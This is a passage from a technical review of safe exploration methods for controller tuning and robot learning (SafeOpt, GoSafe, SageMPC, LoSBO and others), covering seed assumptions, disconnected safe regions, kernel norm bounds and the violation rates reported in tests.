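This geometric argument does not apply to a learner that certifies settings directly from a Gaussian process, but distance limits such a learner in much the same way. With the kernel $e^{-(x - x')^2/2}$, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a multiplier of 2, a single exact measurement must be at least 14.6 to certify a setting two units away. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) points out that these methods therefore often classify disconnected safe regions as unsafe and never explore them, unless experts supply safe data from several regions. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which deals with mobile networks, warns that a poorly chosen initial set combined with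 cautious exploration can leave the algorithm at the best point of the region it has explored.

SageDynX's guarantee covers a safe policy only if a continuous series of safe policies links it to one that the learner can already certify. Prajapat and colleagues (2025) state the reason for this restriction, which is that a learner cannot discover other safe policies by executing only safe policies.

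Whether two policies are connected also depends on what the engineer lets the learner vary. The offsets −1 and 1.5 are disconnected as long as every trial covers the whole course. If the learner can also choose how far to fly before turning back, it can cross from left to right on short flights, which are safe on both sides and in between, and then lengthen them. The extra parameter removes the gap but enlarges the search space, and an engineer who doesn't know about the gap has no reason to add the parameter.

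### An edge that the learner cannot inspect

The dynamics can block exploration even if the safe region has no gaps. In their 2024 paper, Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can turn only anticlockwise and has an unknown obstacle somewhere on its circle. Suppose data from the starting position certify 30° on either side as safe. To collect more informative data, the pendulum has to approach the edge of this arc, but it can then return only through the other 300°, which the data don't certify. If it detects an obstacle near the edge, it can no longer avoid a collision. The reachable returnable set therefore contains only the starting position, although the data certify 60° of the circle.

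A pendulum able to brake and hold any angle could creep up to the obstacle safely, but it would then have to stay there. SageMPC's theory would still exclude this pendulum, because the theory requires the system to be able to move between any two states in the safe set.

To exclude such systems, Prajapat and colleagues compare two reachable returnable sets. $R_n$ contains the states on round trips over certified ground. $R_{\text{all}}$ contains the states on all round trips that meet the known constraints, such as a speed limit, as if there were no obstacles. The condition is

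$$\partial R_n \subseteq \partial\mathcal{S}_n^p \cup \partial R_{\text{all}},$$

where $\partial$ denotes the boundary of a set. Wherever the learner's round trips stop, either the certified ground must end there, or the system must be unable to go farther within the time $T$ even if all the ground were safe. The pendulum violates this condition. Its round trips stop at the starting position, in the middle of certified ground, although without an obstacle it could go all the way round.

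Prajapat and colleagues prove that every locally controllable system satisfies the condition if its inputs have no limits. Suppose, for contradiction, that the set of states on round trips had a boundary point $x'$ inside both certified ground and the range the system could cover if all ground were safe. Some round trip passes through $x'$. By local controllability, the system could leave that trip just before $x'$, visit any nearby state and rejoin the trip just after $x'$. All nearby states would then lie on round trips too, so $x'$ could not be on the boundary.

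Real motors can apply only limited force. Prajapat and colleagues suggest treating the input as part of the state and its rate of change as the new input. This allows a limit on the force, but not on how fast it changes. They list cars, wheeled robots and drones among the systems that are locally controllable, so the one-way pendulum is unusual in robotics. One-way systems are more common in chemistry, where many reactions run in only one direction.

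### Trying uncertain policies with a backup ready

SafeOpt chooses a setting and waits for the result of the trial. Baumann, Marco and colleagues, who developed *GoSafe* in 2021, observe that a computer can monitor a robot's state during the trial and switch to another policy if the robot gets into danger. The learner can then try policies that it can't certify as safe.

GoSafe stores pairs of a policy and an initial state from which that policy is safe. It has three stages, and in each iteration it runs the first one that still has something to explore:

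1. It runs SafeOpt over the policies, always from the usual initial state.
2. It varies the initial state as well, but tries only pairs that it can certify. This maps the region of states from which some known policy keeps the robot safe.
3. It tries a policy it can't certify, from an initial state inside the mapped region. If the robot reaches the border of the region, a backup policy takes over and the trial ends. Otherwise, the new policy joins the safe set.

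After finding a new safe region, GoSafe explores it using the first two stages. Whenever the mapped region grows, GoSafe also checks whether to retry policies it had interrupted.

The second stage alone could solve the drone's problem if the drone can start a trial anywhere. A drone that starts beyond the pole can't hit it, so GoSafe can change the offset from −1 to 1.5 in certified steps, then move the starting point back along the right-hand side until the drone starts in front of the pole again. This works because the two offsets are connected through safe pairs of offset and starting point, even though they are disconnected when the starting point is fixed in front of the pole.

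Baumann and colleagues prove that GoSafe never violates the constraints, with the same high probability as SafeOpt. It also finds the global optimum if the path of the best policy never touches the border of the largest region that GoSafe can map from its seed. An engineer can't check this condition in advance because the best policy is unknown. The guarantee therefore still depends on the seed, although it covers more than SafeOpt's.

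GoSafe was tested on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole hinged to the end of the arm must stay upright. The learner tuned two gains, and both angles had to stay within 90°. After 20 trials in the first stage, it had the best controller SafeOpt could find, and it then spent 100 trials on the second stage. The pole never fell in any run, and although the backup policy interrupted most trials in the third stage, the learner eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller.

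A method that discourages violations without forbidding them found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe needed 120 trials before it began to look for a new region. The reward it gained was small, so SafeOpt lost little on this pendulum by staying in its starting region.

### Backups from states already visited

The second stage of GoSafe needs a grid over the state space. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) note in *GoSafeOpt* that this is already difficult with more than three state variables. An arm with seven joints has 14, an angle and a speed for each joint, so even ten values per variable would give 100 trillion grid points.

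GoSafeOpt drops this stage and collects its backups from trials it runs anyway. Suppose a policy completes a safe run that passes through a state $x$. If the state contains everything that affects the future, the same policy will repeat the rest of that run whenever it takes over at $x$, however the robot got there. Every safe trial therefore provides a backup for each state the robot visited.

The argument requires a constraint on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. It would not work for a cost budget like SOOPER's, because the cost incurred before the switch also counts toward the budget.

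GoSafeOpt first explores the region connected to the seed. It then tries the most uncertain policy outside that region and switches to a backup policy as soon as it can't guarantee that all states near the current one are safe. This requires a bound on how far the robot can move between two measurements under any policy. Sukhija and colleagues say the bound can be hard to estimate and suggest controlled experiments, for example with the initial safe policy. But a policy that barely moves the robot gives little idea of how fast an untested one might move it, so the engineer would have to add a large margin.

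GoSafeOpt performed considerably better than SafeOpt in tests on a seven-jointed robot arm, both simulated and real. The arm had to follow a path, and its safe controller settings formed separate regions. But GoSafeOpt cannot explore as widely as GoSafe, because its backups cover only states near earlier runs. In the drone example, all earlier runs pass to the left of the pole, so a backup would probably interrupt any trial aimed at the right-hand side.

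### Data from a related task

Li and colleagues cross gaps with data from a similar system, such as a simulator, where failures do no harm and the data can cover both sides. They model the two systems jointly, so a measurement on one also gives information about the other. Suppose the safety functions of both systems have a prior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, and the simulator gives a value of exactly 1 at some setting. For the real system, the prediction is then $\rho$ and the uncertainty is $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$. With a multiplier of 2, the learner can certify the setting if

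$$\rho \ge 2\sqrt{1 - \rho^2},$$

which means a correlation of at least 0.894. It needs no real measurement on that side of the gap.

In experiments, the method explored several disjoint safe regions and needed less data than methods that used only the real system. Its weakness is that the learner can estimate the correlation between the simulator and the real system only where it has data from both, which at first means near the seed. If the simulator is accurate there but wrong beyond the gap between regions, the first real trial on the other side may fail.

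### A richer seed

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis ask the engineer for more safe decisions at the start. Their algorithm SGP-UCB, from *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, first chooses decisions at random from the seed for $T'$ rounds. After that, it always takes the decision with the highest upper bound on the reward among those it can certify. With high probability, the total reward it loses over $T$ rounds is at most

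$$R_T \le M\,T' + \sqrt{C_1\,T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T},$$

where $M$ bounds the difference in reward between any two decisions and $C_1$ depends on the noise. The comparison is with the best of all decisions that satisfy the constraint by a margin $\varepsilon$, including those that SafeOpt could never reach from the seed.

For a linear constraint $g(x) = \theta^{\top}x$ with $d$ unknown numbers in $\theta$, the seed must contain at least $d$ linearly independent decisions. Measuring $g$ at $x$ gives information about $\theta$ only in the direction of $x$. If the seed has fewer than $d$ independent decisions, some direction is perpendicular to all of them, and the learner can never estimate how the constraint changes in that direction. With $d$ independent decisions, every other decision is a weighted sum of them, and its constraint value is the same weighted sum of their values.

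The position of the seed decisions also affects the required length of the first phase, which is proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the seed. For the decisions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, $\lambda$ is 0.5. For $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.1)$, it is about 0.0025, so the first phase takes about 200 times as long. An engineer who slightly varies one working controller will usually produce a seed like the second one.

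A quadratic constraint can create a gap like the drone's, but a single linear constraint can't, because it leaves the safe part of any convex set of decisions convex. Suppose $g(x) = x^2 - 1$, with everything between −1 and 1 unsafe, and the engineer knows only that $g$ is quadratic. Measurements at −2, −3 and −4 give 3, 8 and 15, which determine the parabola, so the learner can certify that $x = 2$ is safe without measuring anything on that side of the gap. However, an error of 0.01 in each measurement can change the prediction at $x = 2$ by up to 0.49, and the prediction can't be relied on if the true function is not a parabola.

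A polynomial constraint of degree $p$ needs $\binom{d+p}{d}$ suitable seed decisions. For the common squared-exponential kernel, $e^{-(x - x')^2/2}$ in one dimension, the paper's analysis requires on the order of $(d + \log(T/\varepsilon))^d$ seed decisions. With $T = 500$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring the constant factor, this is about 160 decisions in two dimensions and more than 20 million in six, where already knowing that many safe decisions would leave little to explore.

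Amani and colleagues compared the algorithms in simulations with this kernel, these values of $T$ and $\varepsilon$, and 100 decisions in two dimensions. SGP-UCB did badly with a small seed because its safe set hardly grew. With a medium seed, it did worse on average than StageOpt, a variant of SafeOpt that expands the safe set before optimising. SGP-UCB did best only with a large seed, when the optimum lay outside the sets that SafeOpt and StageOpt could reach. The order of these results supports the theory, although by the estimate above even the large seed was probably smaller than the theorem requires.

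### Where expansion stops

Yang and colleagues describe the end point of safe exploration as an equilibrium. Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), repeats two steps:

1. It computes the largest feasible zone that the current uncertain model allows.
2. It collects all the data in that zone and removes every transition that contradicts the data or the assumed Lipschitz constant.

The zone can only grow and the model can only become more certain. Exploration stops when the model allows no larger zone and more data from the zone would not make the model more certain. At that point, the zone may still be much smaller than the true dynamics would allow. For example, exploration stops immediately in the earlier system $x_{t+1} = a x_t$, whose only certified start without a reset was $x = 0$.

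In theory, the zone can consist of several separate parts. Yang and colleagues expect that, in practice, exploration will expand at its edges and stay within the part where it started. To explore another part, someone would have to restart the system there.

Two simulated tasks on a grid were used to measure how the learner's starting knowledge affects how much it can explore. In one, a mass moves along a line, and in the other, a motor holds a pendulum within a range of angles and speeds. The learner knew the true dynamics exactly within a certain distance of the resting state and only roughly elsewhere. The table shows what share of the true maximum feasible zone it could explore.

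| Task | Exactly known states (radius in grid steps) | Exactly known inputs (radius in grid steps) | Share of the maximum zone explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a line | 0 | 0 | 0.04% |
| Mass on a line | 1 | 1 | 0.44% |
| Mass on a line | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| Mass on a line | 5 | 2 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 2.55% |
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 | 4.55% |
| Pendulum | 3 | 2 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum | 4 | 2 | 62.71% |

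For the mass, one more grid step of known states let the learner explore the whole zone instead of almost none of it. The assumed Lipschitz constant had a similar effect. With values of 1.73 (the true one) and 1.9, the learner explored the whole zone, but with 2.0 it explored only 1.08%. The grid probably contributes to this drop, because a measurement at a neighbouring point leaves 9 possible next states with a constant of 1.9 and 13 with 2.0.

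The pendulum results are harder to interpret. Finding the most certain model exactly is computationally intractable, so SEE uses an approximation that may miss some transitions it could have removed. Yang and colleagues can't say how much of the missing 48% in the default setting is due to this approximation and how much no safe learner could have explored.

### How often the limit matters

The size of the problem varies across existing experiments. SafeOpt lost little on the Furuta pendulum and considerably more on the robot arm, while a slightly smaller starting region stopped SEE almost completely. But researchers usually choose such examples because they show the effect, and Yang and colleagues varied only the starting region's size, not its location. Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt from many seeds, but on randomly generated functions, which don't show how often real machines have separate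 safe regions.

A more direct test would run SafeOpt on one real task from many seeds and compare each outcome with the best safe controller found by an unrestricted search. The seeds should be controllers that engineers would actually start from, such as those produced by independent manual tuning or by simulators with different errors. The unrestricted search would cause failures, so the experiment needs a robot that can survive them, such as the Mini Wheelbot. With 100 seeds and 30 five-second trials for each, the SafeOpt runs would take a little over four hours, not counting resets.

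If almost all seeds led to nearly the same performance, GoSafe's extra trials would rarely be worth running. If the outcomes fell into separate groups, the share of seeds in the worse groups would be an estimate of the risk of relying on a single seed. Repeating the experiment with a different set of tuning parameters would then show whether the gaps between groups come from the machine or from how the engineer parametrised its controller.

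## What the assumption costs, and what happens when it is wrong

An engineer has to justify calling the starting region safe before exploration begins. Koller and colleagues admit that an invariant region and a matching controller are difficult to find for general systems, but SafeMPC assumes both are available. It also assumes a known limit on how complicated the physical model's error can be, and if that limit is too low, the safety proof no longer holds.

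### A bound that nobody has measured

To show that a region is invariant, an engineer has to bound where the system can go from every state in it, including states it has never visited. With a Gaussian process, these bounds depend on $B$, the assumed limit on the norm of the unknown function. Estimating $B$ by measuring the function is circular, because the measurements must be safe and the engineer needs $B$ to know which ones are. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) raises the same objection to estimating a Lipschitz constant from data.

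Safe data can also be misleading. Suppose the system $x_{t+1} = a x_t$ starts at 1, and an engineer tunes $a$ to bring the state close to zero within 100 steps. The final distance from zero is $a^{100}$. This distance grows by less than 0.0001 as $a$ goes from 0.8 to 0.9, but at $a = 1.1$ it is about 13,800. A slope estimated from the stable settings would be far too small at the edge of the safe region, where the learner most needs an accurate one. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, use the same kind of system to explain why they expect the largest norms in unsafe areas.

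The norm is harder to judge than a slope. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for it and found none that gives an upper bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Several yield only lower bounds when computed from a finite number of points. Another splits the function into waves and gives high-frequency ones much more weight. For the kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, raising the frequency of a ripple from 2 to 4 radians per unit of distance doubles its steepest slope but multiplies its contribution to the norm by about 20. An engineer may know how steep a response can be, but is unlikely to know its fine ripples that precisely.

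### How a wrong bound spreads

In the earlier system $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t$, the backup controller $u = -1.1x$ keeps the state within $|x| \le 0.45$ if $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.3. Suppose the engineer believes that it does, but $a$ is really 1.95. From $x = 0.45$, the largest disturbance, 0.1, takes the state to 0.48, where the controller computes an input of magnitude 0.53 but the limit is 0.5. With the input held at that limit, four more such disturbances in the same direction take the state to 0.54, 0.65, 0.88 and 1.31, which violates the constraint $|x| \le 1$.

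If disturbances are mild, a system could run for a long time without leaving a region that isn't invariant, so a record of safe operation doesn't prove invariance. Every SafeMPC plan ends in the starting region, so if that region is wrongly certified as invariant, none of the plans is guaranteed to be safe.

The seed can also be correct while the expansion from it is wrong. In the earlier Gaussian process example, one measurement of 1 at $x = 0$ certified everything up to 0.46 with a multiplier of 2. If the function is complicated enough to need a multiplier of 4, the same measurement certifies only points up to 0.22. A learner using a multiplier of 2 may then measure at 0.45, which should not have been certified, and if no failure occurs, it expands again from there.

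SafeOpt and SageMPC are designed to keep the tightest bounds found so far, which stops the certified set from shrinking but also preserves mistakes. If a lower bound is too high after three measurements, a fourth measurement that contradicts it cannot lower it. The lower bound may even rise above the upper bound, which is impossible if both are valid. An engineer could stop the run when this happens, although the system may violate a safety constraint first.

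### How often safety failed in tests

Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theorem's multiplier with a rule of thumb. SafeMDP used 2, for example, and GoSafe used 3. To see whether 2 is enough, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each. On average, the function went outside its confidence bounds at one or more points in 27% of the data sets.

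They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 such functions, with 20 measurements per run. Performance in the table is the margin by which the best setting found exceeds the safety threshold, as a share of the largest possible margin.

| Multiplier used by SafeOpt | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
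| Fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| From the theorem, norm set too low (2.5) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| From the theorem, correct norm (10) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| From the theorem, norm set too high (20) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With the norm set at 2.5, the average violation rate was below the allowed 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and the rate for the worst function was 13%. An engineer tuning one machine doesn't know whether it resembles the average function or the worst.

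With the correct norm there were no violations in a million runs, although a 1% limit would have permitted 10,000. The theorem's bounds were therefore much more cautious than necessary here, and nearly a third of the runs never started. This gives engineers a strong incentive to use a smaller multiplier. The functions were artificial, so the rates are a poor guide to how often real machines would fail, but they show that a plausible-looking multiplier can fail badly. Violations also occurred when the kernel's length scale, the assumed distance over which values stay similar, was four times too long.

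### Replacing the norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues' own repair, LoSBO, removes the norm from the safety rule. After measuring a value $y$ at a setting $x$, it certifies every setting $x'$ with

$$y - E - L\,d(x, x') \ge 0,$$

where $E$ is a bound on the measurement noise and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. The Gaussian process now only decides which certified setting to measure next, so a bad multiplier can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. If $E$ and $L$ are valid, safety is certain instead of merely probable. LoSBO has no proof that it explores everything it could, and its inventors suspect that there are cases where it doesn't.

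In the same tests, LoSBO never violated the constraint, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a performance of 90.9%. However, the researchers knew the noise bound and calculated $L$ from the true function, then added 10%. The result shows that LoSBO performs well with correct constants, but not that an engineer can find them. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation, and say that practitioners must judge this case by case.

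Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it during the run. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, computes the norm of each and uses a value near the top as its bound. The bound was too low for two of 200 test functions, well within the 10% the settings allowed. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt caused failures with an assumed norm of 1 and didn't find the optimum in time with an assumed norm of 25, while the new algorithm found it safely. The new algorithm also improved the controller of a real Furuta pendulum in 30 iterations, all safe.

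The proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from, so the random functions are a new prior assumption. The 200 test functions were generated in a similar way to the random ones, so the test gives little evidence about functions of a different kind. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) is a newer attempt to estimate the norm from samples.

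The noise bound can be wrong too. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* describes a test in which the noise grew with the setting and occasionally produced large outliers. An algorithm with the standard bounds violated the constraint, while one that computed its noise bound from simulated samples stayed safe. The standard algorithm used a noise level of 0.00001, but at a setting of 0.5 the real noise was more than 10,000 times as large, so the comparison shows the effect of a badly wrong noise level more than the effect of outliers. The sampling method still needs a known norm and a noise model from which it can draw samples.

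Another option is to accept some violations. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a rule, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, that adjusts the multiplier according to the violations observed so far. If the user accepts a violation rate of 5%, it takes 19 safe trials to offset the extra caution added by one violation. The rule corrects a bad multiplier without requiring the norm to be known, but it relies on violations to do so, so it suits only machines that can survive them.

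### Where experiments depart from the theorems

Koller and colleagues also replaced their theorem's multiplier, which they considered too conservative, with a fixed value of 2. Because they did this and took the safe region from the true pendulum, their simulations tested the planning method but neither of the difficult assumptions.

For SageMPC, the theorem's multiplier is $B$ plus a noise term that grows as data accumulate. In the simulations, Prajapat and colleagues set $\beta_n = 3$, which fixed the multiplier at $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Leaving out the growth matters little, because the noise level in the exploration test was only 0.0001. Even if $\gamma_n$, the most information the measurements could provide, reached 1,000, the noise term would be only about 0.013.

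The missing $B$ matters more. A multiplier of 1.73 satisfies the theorem only if the function's norm is below 1.73. The obstacle functions were random draws from a Gaussian process, so the kernel was right by construction, but the norm bound was wrong. If we draw values at $n$ separate points, the smallest-norm function through them has an expected squared norm of $n$. For 100 points the norm is typically about 10, and it keeps growing as points are added.

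With the right kernel, the intervals were still informative. At any single point, the true value had about a 4% chance of being below the lower bound. That is weak protection for a vehicle that passes through many points, but the researchers saw no violations.

Each variant's 40 exploration runs used only 10 environments, and Fiedler and colleagues' results suggest that failures cluster on particular functions. Even if none of the runs had a violation, failures could still occur in up to about a quarter of all environments, at 95% confidence. If the 40 runs were independent, the true violation rate could be at most about 7%.

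Prajapat and colleagues also recomputed the bounds after each measurement instead of keeping the tightest found so far, so the region certified as safe could shrink, which the safety proof doesn't allow. They chose a prior that counts the starting position as safe. This is a fair way to test exploration from a correct seed, but it doesn't measure how often an engineer would choose a wrong seed.

To test the assumption, researchers would have to make it false on purpose, as Fiedler and colleagues did with the norm. For SageMPC, they could certify a patch of ground that contains an obstacle, or give the planner a kernel that is too smooth, and record how often the measurements expose the error before the vehicle hits something. Common test problems would also make methods easier to compare. Stenger and colleagues call the lack of standard benchmarks for control a significant gap and have started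 a small collection of tuning tasks.

### Time, computation and expert work

Caution limits the learner most at the beginning, when it has little data and the intervals are wide. In the Gaussian process example, raising the multiplier from 2 to 4 cuts the first certified step in half. If the available settings are farther apart than that step, the learner can't move at all.

Returning to the start after every measurement takes time. The cart from the earlier example needs 8 seconds for a round trip to a point 16 m away, but only one second to move a metre and stop. A hundred measurements near that point take 800 seconds if the cart returns to the start each time, and a little over 100 seconds if it can stay nearby.

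The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of parameters. SafeOpt finds its expanders by comparing certified settings with uncertified ones. With 50 values per parameter and half the grid certified, there are about 1.6 million pairs to check for two parameters and almost 10 trillion for four. Fiedler and colleagues consider such algorithms impractical for more than three parameters. A coarser grid saves time but can stop exploration. In Tokmak and colleagues' tests with six and eight parameters, SafeOpt hardly explored, even when it assumed a small norm. Their own algorithm did better by placing finer grids around the settings it had already tried.

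Some methods avoid the grid. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a series of optimisation problems for a numerical solver. On an industrial positioning system, this needed a seventh of the computation of an exhaustive search, and the resulting controller tracked its target 30% better than one tuned by an existing safe learning algorithm. LoSBO's safe set is a collection of balls around earlier measurements, so a version of it called LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball separately. Both methods reduce the computation needed to search from a seed, but an engineer still has to supply the seed.

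Invariant regions are harder to shrink to a manageable size because the engineer has to cover every state in the region and can't just search for one good setting. This is why the grid for the simple drone model in the earlier example had a trillion points.

Resets are easy to overlook because they take no effort in a simulator. In their first experiment, Koller and colleagues let the algorithm place the pendulum at any angle and speed before each of 300 measurements. On a real pendulum, a person or a second controller would have to bring it safely to that angle at exactly that speed. Their second experiment ran for 200 steps without resets.

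The assumption also takes up an expert's time. To get SafeMPC's guarantee, an engineer has to supply a physical model, a kernel, a norm bound, a noise level, Lipschitz constants for the model's gradient and for its error, an invariant region and a backup controller. The engineer can't find these by trial and error on the machine, because an unsafe trial during tuning does the same damage as one during learning.

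### The case for stating the assumption

Defenders of a safe start can reply that every controller for an imperfectly known machine rests on assumptions. An engineer who trains a controller in a simulator assumes that the simulator is accurate enough, often without specifying how accurate it needs to be. A safe seed and a Lipschitz constant are at least explicit assumptions, so a colleague can dispute them before the first run, and the engineer knows which ones to re-examine after a violation.

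These methods also require much less than a full model. LoSBO needs one safe setting and limits on the function's slope and the noise, but the function can otherwise have any shape. SafeMPC can start from a poor physical model.

Engineers can check some of these assumptions without exploring. A parked car is safe if its brakes hold and it isn't parked in a dangerous place. In the drone and pole example, no one has to measure a Lipschitz constant, because geometry alone shows that the clearance changes by at most 1 m for each metre the drone moves sideways. Control engineers have also used slope and noise limits for decades when fitting models to data.

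This defence works well for seeds and for slopes with a physical meaning, but not for the norm. An engineer can state $B = 10$ as explicitly as $L = 1$ and still have no way to tell whether it is true. Assuming a bounded norm is still common, though. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a standard regularity condition and acknowledges that the kernel may not be able to represent the true safety boundary.

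According to Fiedler and colleagues, someone who picks the multiplier by experience is no longer solving the problem SafeOpt was designed for, in which every violation matters. They call the result a form of cautious optimisation, and the theorem's probability of safety doesn't apply to it.
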